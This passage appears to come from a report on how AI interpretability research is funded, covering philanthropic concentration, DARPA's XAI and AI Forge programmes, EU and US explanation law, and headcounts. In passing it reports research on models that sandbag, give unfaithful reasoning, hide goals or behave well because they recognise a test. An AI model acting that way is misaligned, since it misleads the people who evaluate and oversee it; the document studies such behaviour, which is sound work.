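Philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses from public information, puts Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million, nearly three quarters of what the listed funders gave. SFF gave $35 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million and Manifund $6 million. These sums cover all of AI safety, so they don't show who dominates interpretability funding, and the list leaves out some relevant donors, including Astera.

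Critics worry that when a few people with similar views control most of the money, researchers who disagree with them will change their plans or leave. The two calls give this worry some support, since both funders favour demonstrated uses and black-box baselines and are wary of SAE research that only improves a standard score. These preferences may be the right lessons from the disappointments of 2025, but if they are wrong, few other foundations have enough money to correct the mistake.

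Asked about concentration, Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that Coefficient's research and recommendations were always meant as shared infrastructure for any donor. This could bring in new money without making the choices more varied, since ten donors who follow one adviser may fund much the same projects as a single large donor.

Another reply is that the scarce resource is people who can judge proposals. Someone recruiting for Coefficient argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, and that most of this money is held up because there are very few advisers. If so, another rich donor would add little variety without its own staff. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety and Schmidt Sciences has 2.

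Open Philanthropy's approach to SAEs is the best evidence against the criticism. When SAEs were the most popular method in the field, it asked applicants to look elsewhere and discouraged small variations. A large funder can resist a fashion because it sees the whole set of proposals, while each researcher sees only what others have published. This is a weak safeguard because it depends on the funder's staff.

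Funding may also be becoming less concentrated. If the bulletin's 2026 forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will drop to about 56% even as its spending rises to $1 billion, because other funders are growing faster. However, some of the new funders draw on existing donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz both helped start Lightcone Commons, which uses the same selection process as SFF.

Much of the rest comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed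 to AI. Chen (2026) records one reply in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, which is that safety money might matter much less if AI crashed. That may be true of urgent practical work, but a crash would leave more time for ambitious research while making its funders poorer.

### Can short grants pay for long projects?

None of the calls above guarantees more than three years of funding for an ordinary project, and Amodei expected reliable diagnosis of advanced AI to be five to ten years away. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be enough time for it to matter.

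Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, lets founders apply for more money whenever their work is going well, even three months after the first grant. This suits projects with early successes, but is less help to someone who spends two years on a theory before knowing whether it works. That person will also struggle to hire anyone who wants a secure job. General support for an organisation, which Open Philanthropy also offered in 2025, is more flexible because the recipient can continue a slow project alongside quicker ones.

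A ten-year programme on two-year grants needs four renewals. If each has a 70% chance, the programme has a 24% chance of lasting ten years. With five-year grants it needs one renewal, so the chance is 70%. If a researcher can apply to three funders who decide independently, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, then at least one will agree 97% of the time. The programme then has a 90% chance of lasting ten years on two-year grants. If all three always make the same decision, the chance is again 24%. Short grants therefore harm long projects much more when funders think alike. Three funders supported Timaeus through its first three years, but they weren't fully independent, since grantmakers in this field often know one another and rely on the same advice.

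## Government research programmes

A government agency has to connect the research it funds to a public task such as defence, science or safety, while a foundation can fund whatever interests its donor. The best-known public programme in this field came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds technology that the US military may need.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

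DARPA formulated its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, asked for proposals in August 2016 and funded research from May 2017 to 2021. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of helping "end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These end users depend on a system's output but may know nothing about how it works. DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation and the operator of an autonomous system deciding how to use it on future missions.

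The research covered explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams each built a model and an interface that presented explanations to users as pictures, text or dialogue. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation effective for the person receiving it. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

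*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three strategies for making models explainable. "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or produces explanations along with its answers. The "interpretable models" strategy uses more structured methods, such as short lists of rules. "Model induction" treats the system as a black box. Researchers vary the input, record how the output changes and fit a simpler model that imitates the original. DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, and it funded a range of techniques so that future developers could choose the balance they needed.

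The programme was large compared with other interpretability grants. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), a budget document, lists $17.4 million for XAI in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for about $26 million in 2020. These amounts total about $62 million and exclude the programme's first months and last year. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, according to Daigle's *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (2017), or about eight times the largest grant in Schmidt Sciences' pilot on deception. If all 11 development teams had contracts of this size, the contracts would have cost about $88 million in total.

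### Testing explanations on people

DARPA required every development team to test its explanations on users. In the first phase, the teams planned experiments with four conditions. Some participants would use the new system with its explanations, some would use it without them, some would see only partial explanations, and a control group would use a leading conventional system that gave no explanations. The difference between the first two groups measures what the explanations add, and comparison with the control group shows whether making the system explainable reduced its performance.

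To measure success, the evaluators asked users to rate how satisfying an explanation was and, as a test of their mental model of the system, to predict what it would do in a new situation. They also measured how well users did the task and whether users knew when to rely on the system.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a system classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an analyst accepts 60 of its correct answers and 10 of its mistakes. If persuasive explanations lead the analyst to accept all 100 answers, trust rises, but the number of accepted mistakes doubles to 20. DARPA asked for "appropriate" trust because it wanted users to reject the system's errors as well as accept its correct answers.

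About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, summarised the results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

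Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists, using a system that examined medical images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is common in battlefield injuries. To explain a decision, the system showed the radiologist images from its training data, with and without the condition. An algorithm picked the examples that should best teach a person the reason for the decision. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned something about the system, but a doctor who can predict its answer may still not know whether that answer is correct.

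A team at Oregon State University tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected a decision, and reward explanations, which show the reward the system predicted for each option. The team compared four combinations of the two, and none was clearly best. The researchers suspected that users couldn't form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of its own, so they built a new agent that did have one and studied how to explain that agent instead. If they were right, a better interface could not have solved the problem.

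### What the managers thought had worked

In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) conclude that no single form of explanation suits everyone. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They also found that the best teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, though researchers often needed encouragement to work across disciplines.

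They also found that explanation and accuracy did not always conflict, although DARPA had assumed they would. Training a system to explain itself gives it extra information about what it should learn. In a related example from Turek's presentation, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training, and corrected the prediction if it wasn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and by 1.4 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft.

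The original plan was for the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work. This proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also intended to test all the systems on common problems in the second phase, but decided it would learn more from a wide variety of problems. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system to score the design of each user study. The change gave teams more freedom but made it much harder to say which of the 11 approaches was best. The managers were judging their own programme, so their admissions of failure are more convincing than their statement that it had made a significant contribution.

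### Why it favoured explanations of single decisions

An analyst looking at a single recommendation mainly needs to know whether to act on it, so DARPA's call listed "an explanation of individual decisions" first among the benefits for the user. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) makes the same case with the example of a judge who uses an algorithm's prediction of reoffending to pass sentence. The judge is responsible for the sentence and so needs to know the reasons behind the prediction. Many of the programme's techniques produced post hoc explanations of individual decisions.

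DARPA also wanted users to understand a system's general strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. Someone studying the mechanisms of a network could have claimed to serve those aims, but the funding conditions made this difficult. A development team had to deliver a model and an interface as one system and then show that the system helped people. A researcher who had worked out a circuit in detail but had no users could not have run that evaluation.

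The call was more open to methods that did not examine the model's internals. It suggested that a second network might learn to explain the first without identifying the first network's features, and that story generation might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible explanation can satisfy a user and still be false. DARPA's prediction tests offered some protection, because a false explanation should eventually lead the user to predict the wrong behaviour. But an explanation that is roughly right about common cases can pass a short test.

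The programme still funded some mechanistic interpretability. A team led by Raytheon BBN, with researchers from MIT and elsewhere, matched individual neurons in image models to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Charles River Analytics looked for familiar concepts inside a network, then included or removed them to measure their effect on its output. It demonstrated the method on a pedestrian detector and an agent that played the Atari game *Amidar*. But each project needed to understand only as much of the network as would fit into an explanation for a user, and the programme gave the researchers no reason to account for the rest.

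The call for proposals and the list of winners are good evidence of what DARPA wanted, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's goals, since teams already interested in user explanations had the most reason to apply. The rejected proposals would show more clearly how much mechanistic work DARPA passed over.

### Methods, people and vocabulary

DARPA's programme produced a public collection of software, XAITK, and a large body of work on saliency maps. It also supported network dissection, which labels the units in an image model by the concepts they respond to. This method was a forerunner of later attempts to label the features of language models. David Bau, who helped develop network dissection at MIT, now works at Northeastern University, which hosts the National Deep Inference Fabric.

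Antonio Torralba, another member of the MIT group, co-wrote *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which concerns explanations for researchers who want to know whether they are true, rather than for DARPA's end users. The team gave an AI agent the components of circuits that people had already analysed and asked it to work out what each component did. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the underlying language model seemed to have memorised at least one of the original papers. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. One component was supposed to attend to the previous token, but in a test on 150 passages, that token received its strongest attention only 42% of the time.

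These careers show that the programme supported people who later did mechanistic work, but not that it caused that work, because several of the researchers had started labelling neurons before DARPA's funding began.

The programme's name probably had the widest influence. Researchers had used the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" before, but DARPA's programme helped make "XAI" the usual label for a field. Gunning and Aha say the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of how people explain things. The label spread much further than the practice of testing on users, which Suh and colleagues found to be rare.

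In 2021, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the AI apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". They had little reason to design a programme for models that might deceive their operators. In 2026, DARPA was asking researchers to assume that an AI agent might not be trustworthy.

### AI Forge

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan called for a DARPA-led programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". In response, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) created AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing AI.

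DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers published in June, argues that military problems in these areas lack an immediate commercial payoff and so receive too little attention from companies. The agency calls its goal "operational interpretability". Its five challenges in this area were:

- finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predicting how they will behave under stress
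- tracing a failure that develops over many steps, without access to the model's internals
- producing explanations automatically while checking that they are true
- explaining how an AI agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory
- evaluating scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts

The programme still serves an operator, as XAI did, but it requires more of explanations. DARPA now warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful", a risk it had almost invited in its 2016 call by suggesting rationalisation. It also complains that many methods show only that a feature "mattered", and asks for testable causal claims. An academic who studies circuits could much more easily write a proposal for the first of these challenges than for XAI.

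Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the programme's research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA offers companies a chance to use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" on problems that come before commercial competition. Some of the challenges overlap with what companies already want. Anthropic's interpretability team, for instance, now focuses partly on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This overlap makes it less clear that public money is filling a gap, though university researchers could publish methods that a company would keep to itself.

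In a request for information, DARPA described projects of up to one year, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official such as its provost. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore needed the university's approval before DARPA would see it.

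DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the ones a year-long project was meant to address could change before it ends. The list had already changed by late November 2026, when GovSignals, which hosts the programme's forum, showed only two interpretability challenges in the second cycle: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. The question about scientific results had moved to a new area called AI assurance. Automated explanation and the workings of agents no longer had their own headings under interpretability, although work on either could contribute to the remaining two challenges.

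Little research seems to have begun. In August 2026, the forum listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. On November 25, its home page named no funded projects and still gave October 23 as the date for a promised schedule. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had clearly given universities a reason to write about operational interpretability, but there was no public sign that it had funded any university research on it.

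Congress has added even less. In December 2025, Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to spend $10 million on prizes for research into interpretability and adversarial robustness. As of May 2026, congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) showed no progress on the bill since its introduction.

### Science and safety agencies

NSF's most direct contribution to interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which supports researchers without choosing what they study. NSF may provide similar support through the $75 million it put, alongside $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA, into open AI models for science built by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the training data for earlier models, so its new ones may also come with data that outside researchers usually lack. NSF also announced $100 million for five AI research institutes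 and their coordinating hub, but their subjects range from materials to education, and the total doesn't show how much interpretability work they do.

The European Research Council (ERC) gives individual scientists longer to work, with starting grants of up to €1.5 million over five years. It selects recipients on scientific excellence alone. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, one of the senior researchers on Haklay and colleagues' paper, holds a starting grant for work on controlling language models. ERC applicants don't need an end user or a baseline to beat, which leaves room for ambitious work. But other academics judge the applications, so the preference for novelty that affects publishing may also affect the grants.

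Britain's AI Security Institute has an immediate use for interpretability because it tests leading models, often before their release. One of its in-house teams has used models' internals to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund it launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. The fund invited proposals on interpretability, among other subjects.

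### How long each sponsor will wait

Defence agencies judge interpretability by whether it helps someone carry out a mission. XAI gave its teams four years to show that their work did this, and AI Forge gives its teams at most one. The annual budgets are not very different. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing power, Charles River's XAI contract would pay for four people for four years, and a $3 million AI Forge project would pay for six people for one year. Six people might adapt a known method to a larger model in a year, but they would have little time to recover if their first theory of the model was wrong.

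A safety agency needs an answer before a model is released, so it has little use for a complete explanation that arrives late. It can accept a partial tool if the tool catches something that ordinary tests miss. Science agencies can wait the longest, and they accept a new understanding of neural networks as a result in itself.

None of these programmes aims to reverse-engineer a large model completely. The wording of AI Forge's guide comes closest, describing a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior" as the goal, but the length of the programme's projects favours pragmatic work. Another DARPA programme, AI Quantified, aims for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. This is highly ambitious theoretical work, but a guarantee about a model's behaviour need not explain how the model computes. For now, ambitious interpretability research is most likely to win public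 support from sponsors such as the ERC that let scientists set their own goals.

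## Legal demands for explanation

A law can make a company explain its AI systems whether or not anyone there is interested in the research. Most such laws protect people who have lost something, such as a loan or a job, because of a decision, so they require the company to explain that decision. Newer rules on powerful AI models require developers to assess dangers, which could require a deeper understanding of the models.

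### What the laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

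Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words created a right to have a particular decision explained, until the Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The court ruled that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated assessment worked and of its result. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form she could understand.

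The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

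Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no such right, for instance because a person made the final decision with an AI system's help. But the GDPR still covers some of these cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

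US rules on credit are older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. However, according to the official commentary on the rule, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

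| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Meaningful information about automated decisions, and a chance to contest them | Applies |
| US Regulation B | Specific main reasons for refusing credit | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems whose output users can interpret | Starts December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
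| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision | No practical effect until December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for the most powerful | Applies to new models; older ones have until August 2, 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. According to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), Article 86 can formally apply during the delay but covers no systems, because none yet counts as high-risk. The presentation concerned a draft, but the final regulation postponed the same sections.

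A developer that puts a system such as a credit-scoring model on the market before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies an incentive to keep old, opaque designs.

The GDPR may change too. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The amendments were not yet law when the member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

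### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network estimates the chance that an online applicant will repay a loan, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 80%. The bank rejects an applicant who scores 74%. To find out why the score was low, it reruns the network several times, changing one detail of the application each time.

| Detail changed | Estimated chance of repayment | Result |
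|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | Refused |
| Existing debt of €6,000 instead of €9,000 | 81% | Approved |
| No missed payment in the past year instead of one | 79% | Refused |
| Four years in current job instead of one | 75% | Refused |

The second row gives a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €6,000. The table also lists the main factors: debt (7 points), the missed payment (5 points) and time in the job (1 point).

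In the United States, a notice that named the applicant's debts and the missed payment would probably be enough. In the EU, the bank should also say which personal data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on the Dun & Bradstreet case, says it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A short letter giving the data used, the two main factors and the effect of different data would therefore have a good chance of satisfying the GDPR.

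The bank needed four runs of the network to write this letter and did not have to inspect any weights or activations. Even with a complete account of the network's circuits, the bank would still have to write the letter, because that account would not satisfy the law by itself. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

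These methods leave the bank some choice about what to tell the applicant. If the effects in the table add up, a clean payment record and a longer time in the job would also have raised the score to 80%, so the bank could have offered that counterfactual instead. The order of the factors also depends on the comparison. If the bank had tested a debt of €8,000, the missed payment might have come first. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore both comply while giving the same person different reasons.

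Someone also has to be able to check the bank's letter. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't require the company to give a customer all of this. A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority with access to the bank's network could test the letter the way the bank wrote it, by changing the inputs.

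BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should also help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. It wants official guidelines to say so. A counterfactual wouldn't reveal either problem, but records of how the developer tested the system and how the bank's staff used it might. Even this broader right would create more demand for documentation than for mechanistic interpretability.

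### From legal duty to research project

Companies that must explain their decisions have a reason to spend money on doing so. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates that certain high-risk systems will each cost €23,850 to €40,400 to bring into compliance. A bank with ten such systems would spend roughly €240,000 to €400,000 on all the Act's requirements, of which explanation is only one. That could pay for software and legal advice, but not much research. A supplier that sells explanation software to hundreds of banks has a stronger reason to improve its methods, and its customers will want methods that are quick, cheap and easy to defend to a regulator.

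Technical standards could have more influence than budgets, because a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. If a standard specified how to test an explanation, researchers would have a target and companies would have a reason to pay for methods that met it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, which covers how developers manage quality.

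Grant calls show little legal influence. Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, the two philanthropic funders whose calls did most to specify interpretability topics, judged projects by their value for detecting deception or making AI safer, not by whether they would help a lender comply with the law. DARPA had planned its programme on explanations for users before the EU adopted the GDPR. Some public research responds directly to the law. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller et al., 2025), a report available on an Austrian ministry's website, examines the theoretical basis of Article 86. But it is about what the right to explanation means rather than how neural networks work.

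Researchers often cite regulation to explain why their work matters. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, presents legal requirements as a reason to design interpretability into systems from the start. It also calls the AI Act "proposed", although the Act had entered into force a year earlier. This error suggests that the paper used the law as general motivation rather than as a specification. The text would not have helped much as a specification anyway because, as the paper observes, few regulations define a sufficient explanation or how to evaluate one.

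The best evidence that a law changed what people studied comes from counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed them as a way to serve the GDPR's aims. These explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change to get a better result. Many computer scientists have since worked on finding good counterfactuals, such as ones that a person could realistically act on. The law, or at least an argument about it, led to a well-defined problem that researchers could solve without studying a model's internals.

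One paper's influence doesn't prove that the law redirected a field, since counterfactuals are also a natural idea with a long history in philosophy. So far the law seems to have affected how researchers justify their work more than the methods they use. The GDPR requires explanations that the person affected can understand, but Suh and colleagues found that few researchers test explanations on people. Such tests would be far more common if legal demand strongly influenced methods.

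### Explanations that are not true

A post hoc explanation can be persuasive without describing what the model did. Ramachandram and colleagues warn that such explanations can create inappropriate confidence in opaque systems, and recommend models that are interpretable by design whenever performance allows.

Language models can give reasons for an answer that leave out what influenced it. For their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning questions and asked them to explain their reasoning step by step. They added features to the prompts that biased the models towards wrong answers, such as a remark that the user suspected a particular answer was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one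 mentioned the bias.

These models wrote their explanations before their final answers, so the explanations weren't strictly post hoc. But a bank that asked a language model to assess an application and justify the result would run the same risk. The model might reject an applicant because of a foreign-sounding name, but give a plausible explanation based on debt.

The counterfactual in the loan example is safer because the bank got it by running the model, so this network would in fact have approved this applicant with a debt of €6,000. It could still mislead by omission. If the network also penalised the applicant's postcode and the bank never tested a different one, the letter would be accurate but would not reveal the discrimination.

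Defenders of legal explanations can accept all this and still want them. BEUC argues that people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't detect errors or challenge an unfair outcome. If the bank cites a missed payment and the applicant has never missed one, they can have the record corrected and apply again. For that purpose, the reason has to be specific enough to dispute and binding on the bank, but it doesn't have to be a full account of the network.

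This reply is convincing when the data are wrong, but much weaker when the model is wrong. An applicant who receives a false reason may spend a year paying off debt and then be refused again. The Court of Justice insists on an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation doesn't satisfy the GDPR, however helpful it sounds. That creates some demand for research on whether explanations are faithful, although changing a credit model's inputs will often be a good enough test.

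### Risk assessment for powerful models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a later deadline for models that were already on the market.

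A developer that takes these duties seriously could need methods for examining a model's internals. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example suggests that a model may behave well partly because it recognises a test, so a risk assessment based on behaviour alone can be too favourable. As models get better at recognising tests, such assessments become harder to defend, and companies with legal duties have more reason to fund alternatives.

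Official guidance allows for interpretability evidence but doesn't require it. The main guidance is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate. A company can follow the code without running any interpretability experiments if it considers other evaluations sufficient. The Commission presents the code as a tool for compliance comparable to a standard, but the code has less legal force because following it creates no presumption that a company has complied. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

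Orgad and colleagues suggest that policymakers' requirements may push developers to fix problems, and that policymakers need summaries of a whole system rather than reasons for one decision. That brings regulators' needs closer to what safety researchers study. But the Sonnet 4.5 result needed only one steering vector, so even a strict duty to assess risk would, for now, mostly create demand for pragmatic tools. Ambitious work would gain more if regulators refused to accept a model until its developer could rule out hidden goals. Regulators can't reasonably set that condition while no method can meet it, so someone else would have to pay to develop one.

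## Counting the people and the money

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers or of what their work costs. Estimates of how the field divides its effort come from staff lists, counts of papers and records of grants, all of which can misrepresent the same person's work. Suppose a doctoral student spends half the year tracing circuits and half building a deception probe. A staff list puts the student under whatever subject best describes the whole research group. A count of papers gives the two projects equal weight if each leads to one paper, and leaves out a project that fails. A grant database may omit the student if a university scholarship covers the costs.

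### Staff lists

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that active technical AI safety organisations had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, about twice McAleese's estimate for 2022. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to it. McAleese listed 70 organisations and made an intuitive guess for each after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Interpretability was among the three largest categories, along with language model safety and a miscellaneous group.

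The rows McAleese labels as interpretability add up to 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic has 40 of them, Goodfire 29, the nonprofit Transluce 15 and David Bau's group at Northeastern University 12. Six smaller groups share the other 26.

Giving each organisation only one label distorts this figure in both directions. The 40 FTEs at Anthropic are McAleese's estimate for all of its technical safety research, so some of them probably don't work on interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs and OpenAI's 15 are counted under other labels, although both companies have interpretability teams. Adding just the eight people who signed Google DeepMind's statement on pragmatic interpretability would raise the total to 130.

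Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted safety staff at the companies, and one said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that the company figures could be too low, partly because many employees work on safety only some of the time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the other main count of the field, supports the criticism. It names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and although some do little technical research, 40 people would be very few for the rest.

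Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 version, and suggested that the true current total might also be 50–100% higher than estimated. If the same error applied to interpretability, the 122 would become 183–244. But some of the upward revision came from a change of method. McAleese now assumes that an organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the estimates for early years, so that part of the revision isn't evidence that the 2025 total is too low.

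The gap is probably larger for universities. The list includes only two academic groups under interpretability, with 17 FTEs in total. It omits Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion, which has steadily published interpretability papers.

No 2026 edition of either count seems to have appeared by early December 2026. McAleese found that technical safety staff had grown by about 21% a year, and one year at that rate would take 122 to about 148. That projection is rough, because Goodfire raised most of its money after the count, and Timaeus, with 8 FTEs, has merged into a new organisation.

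### Sorting research by its goal

McAleese's list can't show how many people do ambitious work, because a single organisation may do both ambitious and pragmatic work. Arb Research's review is more useful because it divides the field into research agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods, aims or people. For most agendas, it gives a range of FTEs and a list of papers and posts from December 2024 to November 2025. Arb Research doesn't sort the agendas into ambitious and pragmatic, so the grouping in this table is one possible reading of the agendas' aims.

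| Agenda | What the researchers do | FTEs | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious** | | | |
| Reverse engineering | Find circuits and describe what they compute | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into features, mostly with SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Causal abstractions | Test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structures form during training | 10–50 | 14 |
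| Representation geometry | Look for simple shapes in activations | 10–50 | 13 |
| Heuristic explanations | Seek formal explanations that predict extreme behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
| *Total* | | *181–440* | *112* |
| **Pragmatic** | | | |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to present safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
| Activation engineering | Steer models | 20–100 | 15 |
| Monitoring concepts | Detect concepts such as deception in activations | 50–100 | 11 |
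| Deception detectors | Build and test lie detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after fine-tuning | 10–30 | 9 |
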